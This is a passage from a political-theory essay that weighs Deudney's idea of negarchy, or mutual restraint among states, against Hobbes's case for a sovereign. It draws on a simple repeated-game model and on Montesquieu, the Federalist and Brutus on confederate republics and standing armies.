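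Deudney can answer that a quiet autocracy is safe only while its ruler wants it to be. Syria looked stable in 2005, more than twenty years after Hafez al-Assad's forces killed some 30,000 people in crushing the Muslim Brotherhood. In 2011 his son turned the army on protesters, and the United Nations estimates that more than 300,000 civilians died in the first ten years of the war that followed. Harff's statistical work also supports this answer. Where other risk factors were present, the failure of an autocratic state was three and a half times as likely to lead to genocide or political mass murder as the failure of a democratic one. But this answer gives up some of the symmetry between anarchy and hierarchy, because everyone in a village without government has reason to be afraid all the time, while the danger under an autocrat may be remote for decades and varies enormously from one ruler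 to the next.

Civil wars seem to support Hobbes's case for a strong state, but he needs a further argument to show that only a ruler with unlimited power can enforce the law. In Sierra Leone, some 50,000 people died between 1991 and 2002 in a war that a competent army and police force would probably have ended in its first year. Some government soldiers joined in the looting. The country plainly needed a state strong enough to enforce the law. Denmark has such a state and could suppress an armed gang far more easily than Sierra Leone could, yet Danish courts and voters can still restrain their government.

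No one has ever lived under a world state, so the last case depends on reasoning alone. One reason Hobbes gave for trusting a king is that a king cannot be rich, glorious or secure if his subjects are too poor or weak to fight his enemies. A world sovereign would have no foreign enemies and would lose this motive for treating people well. But Hobbes also thought that rulers oppress their subjects mainly to extract what they need for defence, and a world sovereign would have no such need.

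Other countries matter more when a government goes badly wrong. The Khmer Rouge fell in January 1979 because Vietnam invaded, and Cambodians who reached Thailand survived because there was a border to cross. Under a world state, neither invasion from outside nor escape abroad would be possible. That would make the worst outcome worse, but it doesn't show that this outcome is likely.

### Is a bad sovereign better than none?

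Hobbes, who had seen the English Civil War, acknowledged that sovereigns do harm but argued that the worst any government does to its people is hardly noticeable beside the miseries of civil war. Cambodia, a country of about seven million, shows that this is false as a general rule. Rummel attributed 514,000 deaths there between 1967 and 1987 to war and rebellion and about 3.2 million to killing by governments. Harff prefers a lower toll of 1.2 to 1.3 million for the Khmer Rouge years, but that is still more than twice Rummel's figure for the wars. Hobbes relied on rulers' self-interest to protect their subjects, but it failed in Cambodia because the Khmer Rouge leaders regarded much of the population as an obstacle to the society they wanted.

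His view is much stronger as a claim about ordinary governments. Historians estimate that western Europe had perhaps 20 to 40 homicides per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages and about one in the twentieth century. A leading explanation is the growth of states that could enforce their laws. Most people are probably safer under a mediocre dictator than in a collapsed state. But the decline in homicide does not vindicate unlimited power, since it came early in England and the Low Countries, where rulers' power was among the more limited in Europe.

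There is also some support for Hobbes among states. In 2007 the political scientist David Lake found that countries subordinate to a stronger one spend significantly less of their national income on defence, as if they had traded some sovereignty for protection. Japan kept its military spending near 1 per cent of GDP for decades under American protection. But Japan could refuse American requests, and often did, so this is not hierarchy in Deudney's sense. The second anarchy has also become less deadly without a common ruler. *The Declining Risk of Death in Battle* (Lacina, Gleditsch and Russett, 2006) found that the risk fell significantly after the Second World War and again after the Cold War. Wars in Ethiopia and Ukraine have since reversed part of the decline, and a falling average is weak evidence about the chance of a nuclear war.

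Deudney is right that a government can be as deadly as the anarchy it replaces, but anarchy and hierarchy are less alike than he suggests. Intense anarchy endangers almost everyone, while the danger from unchecked rule varies widely, as Saudi Arabia and the Khmer Rouge show. A people with no effective government may reasonably accept a bad one as a first step, but that doesn't justify accepting unlimited government permanently unless it is impossible to limit a sovereign.

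Hobbes thought anarchy and hierarchy were the only alternatives. He argued that limiting a sovereign requires a greater power, which then becomes the new sovereign. If several bodies share authority and disagree, they will fight because no judge stands above them, which is how he explained the war between king and Parliament. Britain's later history seems to refute this, since its kings, ministers, Parliament and courts have limited one another for more than three centuries, and there has been no civil war on the island since 1746. But Hobbes allowed an assembly to be sovereign, so he could reply that Parliament simply took the king's place, as it has the last word on the law and there is only one army. A union that could keep the peace among members with their own armies would be a stronger counterexample.

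## Mutual restraint without a sovereign

Deudney proposes negarchy, or mutual restraint, as a third ordering principle alongside hierarchy and anarchy. Hobbes had no place for it, and neither does most modern realism. *Binding sovereigns* (Deudney 1996) describes realists as seeing hierarchy inside each state and anarchy outside it. To avoid ambiguity, Deudney suggested calling a state that fits this picture a "hier-state". France under Louis XIV is a close example.

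Negarchy depends on whether others can stop each holder of power, be it a president, a general or a member state, which is a separate matter from how much power the centre has. In *The Philadelphian system*, Deudney called negarchy an "intermediary structure", which misleadingly suggests a point halfway between anarchy and hierarchy. That point would be a weak government, which can combine the dangers of both, as Sierra Leone's did during its civil war.

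A ruler's good intentions do not count as a restraint in this sense. Frederick II of Prussia all but abolished torture within days of coming to the throne in 1740, and that December he invaded Silesia. Nobody in Prussia could have prevented either decision. Reilly notes that Deudney repeatedly insists that such a hierarchy, however moderate its ruler, differs in kind from a republic with restraints built into its institutions. Such restraints can operate within and between states, and in *Bounding Power* Deudney writes of "balances all the way up and down".

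Political orders differ in who may lawfully use force against whom, and in who can stop them. In anarchy each actor decides for itself, and only a stronger actor can stop it. In hierarchy the ruler decides, and nobody can stop him. In negarchy no single actor may decide alone to use the most dangerous kinds of force, and several others have the right and the means to stop one that tries.

### Negative federalism

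Negative federalism is the form negarchy takes among states, a union whose members mainly forbid themselves certain powers instead of handing them to a centre. The term is a descriptive label, not Deudney's own; he writes of a "nuclear republican constitutional union". The label is useful because most people associate federalism with transferring powers to a centre, as the German states did when they formed a federation and gave a common government the power to wage war.

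A note in *The Philadelphian system* quotes an earlier American use of the word "negative", by the South Carolina senator John C. Calhoun. He distinguished the power to act from the power to prevent action, and wrote that it is "the negative power which makes the constitution, and the positive which makes the government". Calhoun wanted each major interest in the country to have a veto, and he most wanted to protect the interest of slaveholders. The enslaved had no veto, and a power to block protects only those who hold it. A union of governments that restrain one another may therefore do little for the people under them.

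Calhoun also thought a constitutional government needs both kinds of power. Poland shows what can happen when the negative kind grows too strong. From 1652 a single deputy could break up a session of its parliament by objecting, and foreign governments paid deputies to do so. The country could not raise an adequate army, and its neighbours eventually divided it among themselves.

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is a small working example of the negative method. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed not to build military bases or test weapons on the continent. The main parties may inspect one another's stations at any time, but there is no Antarctic army to enforce the agreement. Deudney recommends the treaty as a model for the Moon and Mars. Its success is only modest evidence for his larger proposal, because no country had much to gain from a base in Antarctica.

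In *Federation*, the political theorist Jean Cohen also looks for a form of union that is not a state. She wants to revive the idea of federal union to describe new political communities that are neither states nor simply creations of states, instead of calling them a new kind of empire or the beginnings of a world constitution.

### How the restraints work

The basic mechanism is a prohibition that binds everyone, such as the ban on ready nuclear weapons in Deudney's proposed union. The union's own organs would keep at most "the most residual capacities for violence". This reduces the danger that someone will capture the centre. A general who seized the headquarters of a world state could inherit its arsenal, but the union would have little or no arsenal to take over.

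Members would keep their police and conventional armies, so armed force would remain divided among them, though unequally. Pakistan built nuclear weapons largely because India has a much bigger army, and banning one kind of force makes every other kind matter more.

Where dangerous force remains, several authorities would have to agree before anyone could use it. An American missile crew needs two officers to launch, but the president can give the order without anyone's consent. Deudney calls existing nuclear command arrangements despotic and would replace them with "concurrent authorities", so that no one person could decide to use the weapons.

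The classic warning against shared command is the Roman defeat at Cannae in 216 BC, when two consuls led the army on alternate days and Hannibal destroyed it. According to a note in *The Philadelphian system*, the framers of the American Constitution considered having two executives, as Rome did, but the memory of Cannae helped persuade them to choose a single commander-in-chief. Shared authority slows decisions, which is a serious fault in battle but helps when the decision is whether to begin a nuclear war. Craig reports Deudney's argument that a worldwide union could do without the usual apparatus of a strong state because it would have no outside enemies, an argument that holds only if every dangerous state is a member.

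Members would also change their constitutions in parallel, a process Deudney calls correlative constitutionalism. He says it would produce mutual restraint "without building and empowering a general enforcer". Austria's 1999 constitutional law, for instance, forbids making, storing, testing or using nuclear weapons in the country. If several nuclear states adopted the same rule at the same time, a leader who wanted to rearm would have to break domestic law as well as an international promise. Judges, engineers and officers would have constitutional grounds for refusing to help.

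How much the same constitutional clause restrains a leader varies between countries, depending on whether their courts can refuse the leader. In 2020, Russia amended its constitution so that Vladimir Putin could stand for two more terms.

Finally, members could leave. Without a right to withdraw, the union would need some way to hold a member against its will, and an army strong enough to do that could also be used to rule the members. The drawback of such a right is clear from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets a state leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. A union that allows withdrawal therefore depends heavily on what a member can do on the day it leaves.

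### Co-binding

Two states that fear each other can arm and look for allies, which realists call balancing. They can also tie each other into shared institutions that make it hard for either to attack, which Deudney and Ikenberry (1999) call co-binding in *The nature and sources of liberal international order*. They argue that balancing and anarchy sustain each other. Armies built for defence strengthen each government against its own society and frighten the neighbours, who then arm as well. Co-binding is meant to reverse this process, since a state with less to fear from its neighbours can manage with a weaker military and a less independent executive.

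The restraints have to be mutual. After the First World War, the victors limited Germany to an army of 100,000 men while its neighbours kept much larger forces. Germany evaded the limits and then openly rejected them in 1935. Deudney and Ikenberry associate such one-sided binding with hegemony and empire.

Western Europe after 1945 is republican security theory's main example of mutual restraint. In 1952 France, West Germany and four other countries put their coal and steel industries, which they would have needed to fight a war, under a common authority. NATO went further than earlier alliances by planning its members' forces together and creating international commands. West Germany rearmed inside this structure in 1955 and promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. Its neighbours got German help against the Soviet Union without having to face an independent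 German army. The alliance also tied the United States to Europe.

It is harder to show that these institutions caused the peace. According to a summary in India's World, the historian Marc Trachtenberg argued in 2025 that it was mostly the reverse, with the great powers, especially the United States and the Soviet Union, first reaching an accommodation and the institutions resulting from political settlements. France is a difficult case for the co-binding account because West Germany did not begin to arm against it, even though France left NATO's integrated command in 1966 and did not return until 2009.

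But France remained in the alliance and in the European Community, so it had loosened only one of several ties. NATO also outlived the Soviet Union. Co-binding probably helped to preserve a settlement that American power and fear of the Soviet Union had made possible. That would still be valuable, but Western Europe would not be evidence of how rivals without a common enemy or protector would come to bind themselves.

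Deudney and Ikenberry add that co-binding suits liberal states best because their internal structures make it easier to accept limits on the executive. This argument is reasonable, but it poses a problem for any union that has to include China and Russia.

### How negarchy differs from other orders

The test about lawful force separates negarchy from five arrangements that resemble it in some way.

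| Order | Who may lawfully use force? | Who can stop them? |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of power, as in eighteenth-century Europe | Each state, against any other, on its own judgement | A rival coalition, if one forms in time |
| Collective security | The members together, against a state they judge to be an aggressor | Any member with a veto, or enough members that refuse to act |
| Hegemony | In law each state, but in practice the leading state sets the limits | Mainly the leading state's own institutions |
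| Ordinary treaty regime | Each state, within promises it can withdraw | Other parties, by protesting or by dropping their own promises |
| Decentralised state | The central government, throughout its territory | National courts and voters, if the state is a republic |
| Negarchy | No member or common organ acting alone | Other members, courts, and officials in the offender's own country |

The balance of power is the easiest to confuse with negarchy, because both rely on power checking power. When Frederick invaded Silesia, he broke his father's promise, but he did not need anyone's permission to go to war. Austria could answer only by fighting and finding allies, and it never recovered most of the province. In a negarchy, the check exists before the attack, as a right to refuse consent, inspect a site or prosecute an official. Deudney wants to keep balances but have members build them into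 their institutions, so that nobody has to improvise them in wartime.

Collective security leaves weapons in national hands and relies on states to meet an attack with greater force. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, about fifty members of the League of Nations imposed sanctions, but they left out oil, which Italy's army needed. Italian troops took Addis Ababa the following May, and the League ended the sanctions in July. Negarchy aims to remove the means of a sudden attack in advance, so it would depend less on fifty governments being willing to act at the same time. It may still need collective action against a member that cheats.

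Hegemony can look like mutual restraint when the leading state is open. Deudney and Ikenberry describe American leadership as "penetrated", meaning that allies can influence policy because a decentralised and transparent government gives them many points of access. But influence is weaker than restraint. France and Germany opposed the invasion of Iraq in 2003 but could not prevent it. Turkey's parliament did more by refusing to let American troops attack from Turkish soil, but the United States invaded from the south instead. A powerful state can accept binding rules for years and still ignore them when it thinks the stakes are high enough.

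An ordinary arms treaty limits what states do without changing who commands their forces. The United States left the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles on 2 August 2019, after accusing Russia of breaking it, and tested a missile of the banned type sixteen days later. Members of Deudney's union could also leave, but they would have to undo more at home than a treaty member before they could use force, including their own constitutional law, shared control over weapons material and the liability of their officials. An agreement without these domestic changes would still be a treaty.

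A decentralised state may give its regions much freedom, but the centre can take it back. The British Parliament abolished the Greater London Council in 1986, and the council could not refuse. In a federation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, neither the members nor the common government can change the division of powers alone. Negative federalism adds a military safeguard to this legal one, because the common organs would lack the troops to impose a change the members had rejected.

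### An illustration: when restraint pays

The table below uses invented numbers to illustrate when two polities, A and B, might restrain themselves without an enforcer. In each round, both choose whether to restrain themselves or arm. Each cell lists A's gain first, then B's.

| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A arms | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If two states meet only once, each does better by arming, whatever the other does. Both therefore arm and get a payoff of 1, although each would have got 3 if neither had armed. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is close to Hobbes's view of promises without a sovereign.

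The result can change if they expect to meet again. Let *w* be the weight each polity gives to the next round compared with the present one, so that *w* = 0.9 means that a gain next round is worth nine-tenths as much as the same gain now. Suppose also that each answers any cheating by arming permanently. Lasting restraint is then worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *w*). A polity that cheats gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*) in total. Restraint pays if

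3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *w*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, so *w* must be at least one half. At *w* = 0.9, restraint is worth 30 and cheating 14. At *w* = 0.25, restraint is worth 4 and cheating about 5.3.

If the polity that arms alone wins outright, it receives 5 in every round from then on. Cheating is then worth 5/(1 − *w*), which is more than 3/(1 − *w*) for every *w*. Patience no longer helps, because the victim can never retaliate. A more patient polity has more to gain in total from winning, because it places more value on the later rounds.

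Most real cases lie between these extremes. If the cheater keeps its advantage for *n* rounds before the other polity catches up, restraint is worthwhile only when *w*ⁿ ≥ 1/2. For a lead of five rounds, *w* must be at least about 0.87. If instead arming alone has a probability *p* of bringing permanent victory, the condition becomes *w*(1 − *p*) ≥ 1/2. With a 20 per cent chance of victory, *w* must be at least 0.625. With a 50 per cent chance, no polity that discounts the future at all will restrain itself.

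Mutual restraint therefore depends on denying any state a decisive lead. Inspections help by shortening the time a state can cheat undetected. Bans on testing and early weapons work give other states more time to respond. Similar reserve capacities reduce the chance that one side will win a race to rearm. A lead in weapons is not always decisive, however. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it neither conquered nor disarmed the Soviet Union.

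The model also gives the loser 0, when the real loss could be everything it has, so a cautious polity might arm even where the averages favour restraint. But cheating is also riskier than the model assumes, because a failed attempt at victory could end in nuclear war, which is much worse than the cheater's payoff of 1. Permanent arming is a clumsy threat because it punishes the victim as well as the cheater, and a single false alarm would end restraint for good. The model also doesn't show how restraint begins. If each side expects the other to arm, arming is the best response, and both can keep doing it indefinitely.

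### Who enforces the restraints?

The most general objection to negarchy is a dilemma. If nobody can enforce the restraints, they are only promises, which a government may break when it matters most. If somebody can enforce them against the strongest member, that enforcer commands the others, which makes the order a hierarchy. Craig makes a historical version of this objection, based on the failure of international atomic control in 1946.

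Constitutional governments obey restraints that nobody above them enforces. In July 1974 the United States Supreme Court ordered President Richard Nixon to hand over recordings that incriminated him. The court had no army and Nixon was commander-in-chief, but he complied and resigned about two weeks later. He could not count on Congress, his own officials or the soldiers to support him if he refused. Restraint is therefore possible without a supreme enforcer, but the people who made it work belonged to one political community and had lived under the same constitution all their lives. Officials of rival states do not share that kind of loyalty.

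An enforcer is also not a hierarchy in Deudney's sense if those under it can effectively restrain it. For example, a common force might be strong enough to defeat any one member but too weak to defeat them all together. This is conceivable with conventional armies, but nuclear weapons make it much harder, because a violator with a few dozen warheads might deter a far larger force.

Alternatively, the members can enforce the rules themselves, as members of the World Trade Organization do. When the European Union kept its ban on hormone-treated beef in 1999 despite losing the case, the organisation could not force it to comply and instead authorised the United States to retaliate. The Americans put duties of 100 per cent on about $117 million worth of European goods a year, but the ban stayed in place. This method needs no central force, but the members who punish also suffer some harm, so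 each has a reason to leave the job to others. It also works badly against the strongest members. In a dispute about weapons, retaliation may mean rearmament or war, and the union then starts to turn back into a balance of power.

Deudney's 2024 chapter puts more emphasis on enforcement against individuals. He would make criminal law apply to everyone, partly remove the immunity of state leaders, and set up accessible courts with universal jurisdiction over violations. Arresting an official is much less dangerous than attacking a country, and it spares the millions of people who had no part in the offence. But somebody still has to make the arrest, and states don't always do so. The International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Putin in March 2023, but when he visited Mongolia, a member of the court, in September 2024, it received him with a guard of honour. A leader who expects prison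 may also fight harder to stay in power.

The threat of prosecution would probably have more effect on subordinates, whose help any secret weapons programme needs. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona reactor, gave details of the country's nuclear programme to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent eighteen years in prison. Under parallel constitutional limits, the law would protect such a person and punish those who kept the secret. This might deter violations in a country with independent courts, but a technician in a police state would still have more reason to fear the government than a foreign judge.

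The remaining approach is to make violations slow, as Deudney's plan aims to do by lengthening the time between deciding to use nuclear weapons and having them. This fits the arithmetic above, since a breach that takes a year gives the victims a chance to respond before the violator's lead becomes decisive. But delay helps only if other states use the time, and it slows a state that has good reason to rearm as much as one that does not.

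The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran shows the value and limits of delay, although it bound one state far more tightly than the others. American officials estimated that it lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for a bomb from two or three months to about a year. The United States abandoned the agreement in 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits the next year, and by 2023 American officials estimated that it would need only about twelve days. Other governments had watched that time shrink for almost four years without agreeing on a response. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants.

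## The confederate republic from Montesquieu to the Federalist

Deudney's idea of a union that restrains its members without ruling them comes from writers who faced the older problem of how large a republic could be. In Book Nine of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu wrote that a small republic is destroyed by a foreign power and a large one by an internal vice. He thought these dangers threatened good and bad republics alike, and that people would have ended up under the rule of one person if they had not found a form of government that avoided both.

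Deudney calls the two halves of this dilemma the iron laws of polis republicanism, after the Greek word for a city-state. As Reilly summarises them, the first law is that republics had to stay small and poor to survive, because commercial luxury weakened their citizens as soldiers. Those that lasted were in isolated valleys or on islands. The second law is that republics choosing to expand needed strong executives, who became monarchs and then despots. Venice, the Netherlands and England could grow rich without losing their liberal institutions because they depended on navies, which can protect a coast but are poorly suited to occupying their own country's capital.

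### Rome and the second law

Rome was the main example of a republic that grew too large. Deudney (2007) points out in *'A Republic for Expansion'* that the American founders treated the collapse of Rome's constitution as a problem to be solved. The Greek historian Polybius, who lived in Rome in the second century BC, had admired how Rome's consuls, senate and people could obstruct one another. In a Gresham College lecture, Lane (2026) explains that Polybius thought both Sparta and Rome had mixed constitutions, but that only Rome's was suited to expansion.

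Montesquieu, whom the political theorist Jacob Levy quotes at length in *Beyond Publius*, attributed the Roman republic's collapse to changes in its army. While Rome ruled only Italy, its soldiers were citizens with property to protect, and the senate could watch its generals. Once the legions fought beyond the Alps and overseas, they stayed away for years and came to place all their hopes in their commander. Sulla marched on Rome in 88 BC, and Caesar crossed into Italy with his army in 49 BC. By 27 BC, Caesar's heir, Augustus, was in sole control.

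Machiavelli did not think a republic could stay safe by staying small. According to an essay in The Spectator, he argued that city-states that avoided expansion were ruined as soon as circumstances forced them to expand, because they could not keep large armies in the field for long without changing their regime at home. Rome could keep such armies because it enlisted the poor and foreign auxiliaries and kept extending its citizenship, but its growth deepened the divisions within the city.

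Rome is a warning for any theory of mutual restraint. Its magistrates and assemblies continued to check one another, but they did not restrain an army that no longer depended on them. But "iron law" is too strong a term, because the republic survived for about two centuries after Rome took its first overseas territory, Sicily, in 241 BC. Historians also blame the republic's fall on disputes over land and on Rome's treatment of its Italian allies, so conquest was probably one of several causes.

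### Montesquieu on size

In Book VIII of *The Spirit of the Laws*, Montesquieu wrote that a republic naturally has only a small territory. A large republic, he argued, contains men with great fortunes, who come to think they can be happy and glorious by oppressing their fellow citizens. He assigned moderate territories to monarchies and vast ones to despots.

Levy separates three arguments in Montesquieu's case against large republics. First, interests and fortunes diverge as a state grows, so citizens become less willing to put the common good first. They also find it harder to know what the common good is in a country that includes both great ports and remote mountain villages. Finally, a large state needs large armed forces, which tend to concentrate power in one commander. If there is no king to fill that position, a general will fill it. England abolished its monarchy in 1649, and within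 five years its leading general, Oliver Cromwell, ruled the country.

Later writers answered the first two arguments by giving up the ideal of a virtuous and united citizenry. The military argument is harder to answer that way, because a country with many competing interests can still fall to its own army.

### The confederate republic

Montesquieu's remedy was the confederate republic, in which several political bodies agree to become citizens of a larger state. He called it a "society of societies" and thought it combined the internal advantages of a republic with the external strength of a monarchy. He also argued that it was hard to seize. A usurper is unlikely to be equally popular in every member state, and if he becomes too powerful in one, he alarms the others. If he conquers some of them, the rest can fight him with forces he does not control. The members can also put down a revolt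 in any one state, and if the union dissolves, each keeps its sovereignty.

This protection works only if the members keep their own armies. If the union had only one army, a usurper who took control of the union would face no independent force.

In chapter 2 of Book IX, Montesquieu added that a confederation's members should be of the same kind, preferably republics, because monarchies seek war and expansion while republics seek peace and moderation. He considered Germany's mixture of princes and free cities less perfect than the Dutch and Swiss unions. He wrote that Greece was lost once the king of Macedon gained a seat in the Amphictyonic council, a league of Greek peoples. The American Constitution guarantees every state a republican form of government, and Madison cited Montesquieu's German and Greek examples when he defended the clause in *Federalist* No. 43.

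Chapter 3 deals with how members should share power. Montesquieu approved of the Dutch rule that no province could make an alliance without the others' consent, but his model was ancient Lycia, a league of 23 cities in what is now southern Turkey. Large cities had three votes in its common council, middling ones two and small ones one, and they paid for the league in the same proportions. The council also appointed the cities' judges and magistrates, which gave it considerable power within each city and makes Lycia a surprising model for a defender of loose union.

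The historical record of these unions is mixed. In Book X, Montesquieu wrote that it was against the nature of a confederation for one member to conquer another, but conceded that this had recently happened in Switzerland, where cantons had fought each other in 1712. He also reported that Europeans regarded Holland, Germany and the Swiss leagues as "eternal republics". France brought down all three between 1795 and 1806. Their fall shows that confederation did not guarantee security, but not that it was a worse defence than the alternatives, since Napoleon also defeated most of Europe's monarchies.

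Levy argues that Montesquieu preferred the British model, a monarchy in form with the spirit of a republic, to the confederate republic. He favoured it because it was compatible with commerce and refinement, whereas confederation kept its members small, austere and uncommercial. On this reading, Deudney's theory builds on Montesquieu's second-best solution.

### What the states would do to each other

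The proposed American Constitution was the idea's first major test. Between October 1787 and the summer of 1788, Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published the 85 essays of *The Federalist* under the name Publius, urging New York to ratify the Constitution. The opening essays are mostly about security, first against foreign threats and then against threats from the states themselves.

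Some opponents of the Constitution expected separate American republics to live in peace because they were republics and traded with one another. Hamilton replied in *The Federalist 6* that Athens and Carthage were commercial republics and fought as often as the monarchies around them. He added that popular feeling in Britain had repeatedly pushed reluctant kings into war. Law & Liberty's *Refreshing and Disturbing* identifies his targets as Montesquieu and an Anti-Federalist who wrote as Agrippa. Hamilton thus rejected Montesquieu's view of peaceful republics three essays before he relied on Montesquieu's view of federation. His examples are weaker evidence against modern democratic peace theory, since none of these states gave most adults a vote.

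In No. 7 Hamilton listed what the states would fight over, including western land, the duties New York charged on its neighbours' imports, and the shared war debt. In *Federalist No. 8*, he described what would follow:

1. Without fortresses or regular troops, populous states would easily overrun their neighbours but struggle to hold them, so war would consist mainly of raids and plunder.
2. The weaker states would raise standing armies and build fortifications to make up for their smaller numbers.
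3. They would strengthen their executives, because war increases executive power at the expense of the legislature.
4. Their disciplined forces would start to win, and the larger states would copy them.
5. Citizens in constant danger would come to see soldiers first as protectors, then as superiors and finally as masters.

Hamilton argued that Britain had avoided this because an island with a strong navy did not need a large army at home. A united America would enjoy the same advantage, since Europe was far away and its nearby colonies were too weak to pose a serious threat. If the states separated, they would be in the position of the continental powers and would lose their liberty to the armies they raised against one another.

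Hamilton's argument is the clearest early statement of Deudney's claim that anarchy outside a republic leads to hierarchy inside it. Spanish America offers a rough test, since it broke up into separate republics after independence, and many of them fell under military rulers. But the sociologist Miguel Centeno found in *Blood and Debt* (2002) that these countries fought relatively few wars with each other. Their generals more often came to power through civil conflict, which suggests that separate republics can lose their liberty in ways other than the one Hamilton described.

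### Size as a safeguard

Opponents of the Constitution quoted Montesquieu on small republics, and in Federalist No. 9 Hamilton quoted him on confederate ones. Levy finds this somewhat deceptive, because Montesquieu meant a union of small, virtuous republics, whereas the American states were already large and diverse. The union Montesquieu had in mind was also much closer to a defensive alliance, and Publius later criticised the German, Swiss and Dutch unions that were Montesquieu's main modern examples.

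Levy is right about the second point, but Hamilton was fairly open about the first. He wrote that Virginia, Pennsylvania and several other states were far bigger than the republics Montesquieu meant, and that anyone who took the rule literally would have to accept a monarchy or split these states into many tiny, quarrelling commonwealths. He also used Lycia's power to appoint local magistrates to argue that a confederation could be closely involved in its members' internal affairs.

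Madison gave the more original reply in the next essay, *The Federalist 10*, where he argued that a well-built union would control the violence of faction. A small society has few interests, so one can easily become a majority, and its members can easily act together against everyone else. Madison wanted to "extend the sphere" so that a greater variety of interests would make an oppressive majority less likely. Levy thinks Madison took part of this argument from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who had suggested that a large republic would be harder to found than a small one but easier to keep stable.

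Madison answers Montesquieu's first objection by arguing that diversity protects a large republic rather than ruining it. But diversity does not stop a general from seizing control, so Publius relied on divided power for that. *Federalist 51* (1788) explains that under the Constitution the people divide power first between the states and the union, and then among separate branches within each. This gives their rights a "double security", because the two levels of government control each other while each also controls itself. Deudney's "balances all the way up and down" is a modern version of the same design.

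In Federalist No. 46, Madison estimated that the country could support a standing army of at most 25,000 or 30,000 men, and that the states could oppose it with a militia of nearly half a million. This applies Montesquieu's argument about the usurper to the union's own government. The argument assumes that the militias would be well armed and would fight on the states' side. The Constitution let Congress organise and arm them, and it gave the president command of them when Congress called them into national service.

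### Brutus on consolidation and standing armies

The Anti-Federalists, who opposed the Constitution, thought it would abolish the confederate republic it was supposed to strengthen. The most systematic of them wrote sixteen essays in a New York newspaper under the name Brutus. Historians still disagree about who he was.

Brutus began with the text of the Constitution, which let Congress make all laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out its powers, placed those laws above state law, and set no fixed limit on federal taxes. He argued that a state competing with such a government for revenue would slowly wither. The thirteen republics would be consolidated into one, and Montesquieu's objections would then apply. People scattered over so large a country would hardly know their representatives and would have little reason to trust them, so the government would have to enforce its laws with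 soldiers.

Brutus feared the soldiers even more than the politicians who would command them. He cited Caesar and Cromwell. He also cited an English politician's warning, which Levy reproduces, that "the army will dismiss the parliament". A more recent example came from 1783, when unpaid American officers discussed defying Congress. Brutus thought the country had been lucky that their commander was George Washington.

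Publius answered that Congress would have to renew the army's funding every two years, so voters could stop a needless build-up. Levy points out that this is inadequate, since a strong enough army could ignore the rule. A better reply from Publius was that people would watch a national army more suspiciously than their own state's troops, so dangerous force would be safer in national hands. Another was that one union would need proportionately fewer soldiers than thirteen states arming against each other as well as against Europe.

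The last point is sound, but it depends on geography, because a union can keep a small army only when it is far from any strong enemy. Publius admitted that if a foreign threat made a large army necessary, the country would have to risk either conquest or its liberty. Brutus was therefore right that the Constitution offered no firm barrier to a large peacetime army, though he gave too little weight to the armies the states would build if they separated.

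Brutus proposed a general ban on standing armies in peacetime, with exceptions for arsenals, frontier posts and threatened invasion. Even then, raising troops in peacetime would need two-thirds of both houses of Congress. This proposal applied negative federalism to the centre, whereas the Constitution applied it to the states by forbidding them to keep troops or warships in peacetime without Congress's consent. Deudney's nuclear union would restrain both the centre and its members, which puts it closer to Brutus than its debt to *The Federalist* might suggest.

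### The problem of commanding states

The hardest passages for Deudney are in Federalist Nos. 15 and 16, where Hamilton argued that a union cannot work by giving orders to governments. Under the Articles of Confederation, Congress asked the states for men and money but had no power to raise either directly. The legal historian Calvin Johnson found that in its last request for money before the Constitution, Congress asked for $3.8 million and received $663.

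Hamilton, in *The Insufficiency of the Present Confederation to Preserve the Union* (No. 15), called this way of legislating for states the "great and radical vice" of the existing system. He argued that a law without a penalty is only advice, and that a union can impose a penalty through courts or armed force. Courts can punish people, but only an army can make a state obey, so in a union that commands states, every serious breach leads to war or goes unpunished.

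In *The Federalist 16*, Hamilton described two ways a union that governs only through its member states can die. In a violent death, the union attacks a disobedient state, neighbouring states join that state's side, foreign powers interfere, and the first such war breaks up the union. In a natural death, which he thought was already under way, the obedient states see others escape their duties and stop performing their own. He argued that the union could not afford an army large enough to prevent this, and that such an army would produce a military despotism. He concluded that the union must govern individuals directly, through its own courts and officials.

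The Virginia Plan, which opened the Constitutional Convention's debates in May 1787, would have let the union use force against a state that failed in its duties. Two days later, Madison asked the delegates to postpone the clause, arguing that using force against a state would look more like a declaration of war than a punishment.

These essays are a serious objection to a union that rests only on governments' promises. A confederal nuclear union whose members could leave would be close to an alliance by Hamilton's definition. He thought alliances lasted only as long as the parties' interests and good faith sustained them, though he did not consider them absurd.

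But they do not show that order requires an unrestrained superior. Hamilton rejected the army that could have made the union supreme over its members by force. He relied instead on judges who would refuse to apply unconstitutional state laws and on citizens who would side with the union if a state broke the rules. In Deudney's terms, that is enforcement without hierarchy, so long as the same judges and citizens can also restrain the union. Hamilton's approach resembles Deudney's proposal to prosecute individual officials under parallel constitutional limits.

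Hamilton's reasoning also applies more strongly to some duties than to others. He distinguished failing to comply from actively resisting. A state that owes money can break its duty by doing nothing and plead poverty, but a state forbidden to build a weapon can break its duty only by acting, which inspectors may be able to detect. A union whose rules were mostly prohibitions would therefore suffer less from quiet neglect than the Confederation did.

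Experience under the Articles only partly supports this distinction. The Articles also contained prohibitions, and Madison recorded several breaches of them in notes from April 1787. Georgia had made war and treaties with Native American nations, and Massachusetts had raised troops, without the required consent. The Articles had one notable success in settling disputes between members. In 1782 a court of commissioners awarded Pennsylvania the Wyoming Valley, which Connecticut also claimed. Connecticut accepted the decision, although fighting between settlers and Pennsylvanian forces broke out again in 1784.

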